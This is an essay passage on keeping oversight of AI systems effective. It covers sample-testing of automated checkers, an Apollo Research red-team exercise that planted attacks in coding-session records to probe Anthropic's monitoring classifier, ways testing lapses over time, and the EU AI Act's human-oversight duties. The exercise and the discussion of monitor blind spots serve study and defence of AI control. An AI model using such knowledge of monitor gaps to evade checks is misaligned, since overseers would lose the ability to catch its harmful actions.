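An organisation that relies on an automated checker needs people to keep testing it. Naito objects that this only moves the problem, because a checker that can err needs checking itself, and the chain ends with a human reviewer who has limited time. The objection is strong if people have to verify every decision the checker makes, but they can test it on a sample of cases instead. The amount of testing needed then depends much more on how often the checker or the system it monitors changes than on the volume of output.

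Anthropic's work with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, shows what such testing involves. Apollo inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions and gave Anthropic a set of those that the classifier had missed. Anthropic improved the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public. Apollo then tried other attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The classifier now caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but it also missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Over both sets, the share it missed fell from 12% to 7%. (The attacks were more malicious than anything the agent would do unprompted, so this is not an estimate for ordinary use.)

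The newly missed attacks show that an improvement can open gaps elsewhere, so testers should repeat old tests on each new version as well as invent new ones. They would need roughly 500 attacks in each round to have a good chance of noticing if the share of missed attacks rose from 7% back to 12%.

Testing can decline through the same loops as review. A checker that passes every test gives managers a reason to cut the testing budget. A busy team can also keep postponing the next round, because nobody is waiting for the results. After a few years, the people who knew what a dangerous action looks like may have left. This decline could do more damage than a tired reviewer, because one blind spot in the checker affects every action it handles.

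A fixed rule could slow the decline, such as requiring an outside team to test each new version before it goes into use. The testers could also deliberately weaken a copy of the checker from time to time to see whether their tests reveal the fault. An organisation can do this only for systems it controls. Reid and colleagues point out that as AI agents begin to deal with agents from other organisations, the available controls move beyond the reach of any single organisation.

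### Legal duties under Article 14

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that rank job applicants, assess creditworthiness or price health insurance. Their makers have to design them so that the people who oversee them can:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly;
- remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much;
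- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard or reverse that output;
- stop the system.

Article 26 also requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act, including the three above, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

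The main objection is that a rule can put a reviewer in place without making the review effective. The World Economic Forum article argues that a law can guarantee that someone is able to intervene, but not that they can tell when to do so. Naito adds that such rules describe what reviewers must do, but not how their capacity can keep up with the volume. Neither article of the Act sets a minimum time per decision or a minimum detection rate.

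Relins and Birks go further and call human review of general-purpose AI incoherent for many tasks. They argue that a reviewer can't find an error in an AI system's analysis without already knowing the right analysis or working it out. If the reviewer already knows it, the system adds nothing. If the reviewer has to work it out, they repeat the work the system was supposed to save. The argument is convincing for a summary of a long case file, where the worst error may be an omission that only someone who has read the file would notice. It is less convincing where checking an answer is much easier than finding it. For example, a reviewer can confirm that a policy contains the clause a draft quotes without searching the whole policy, and a programmer can run a test without writing the program.

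A legal duty can even strengthen the workaround loop. If the law requires effective review, a reviewer who reports having no time to read the drafts is also reporting a possible offence by the employer. Managers may prefer not to receive such reports, which makes the shortage of time harder to see.

These rules are still worth having. Without them, an organisation may leave out the check altogether, and its staff cannot make up for that by being careful. A reviewer who wants to stop a system is also in a stronger position if the law requires that they be able to. Some duties, such as building in a way to stop the system or explaining its limits, fall on the maker because the user could not easily fulfil them alone.

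Penalties also raise the cost to an organisation of missing an error. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, doubling the cost of an escaped error halves the level of risk at which a reviewer starts to check a draft, if queue pressure stays the same. The law could therefore counteract the backlog loop, but only if regulators can find out when a review involved no real checking.

The World Economic Forum article proposes that rules should require reviewers to demonstrate that they can override the system. EU data protection law already restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, and regulators do not accept token human review as a way around the restriction. The reviewer must have the authority to change the decision and know enough to weigh the relevant data. Results from tests with planted errors would be good evidence that a reviewer can do this. A regulator or an outside auditor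 would have to choose the errors, because an organisation that writes its own test has a reason to make it easy.
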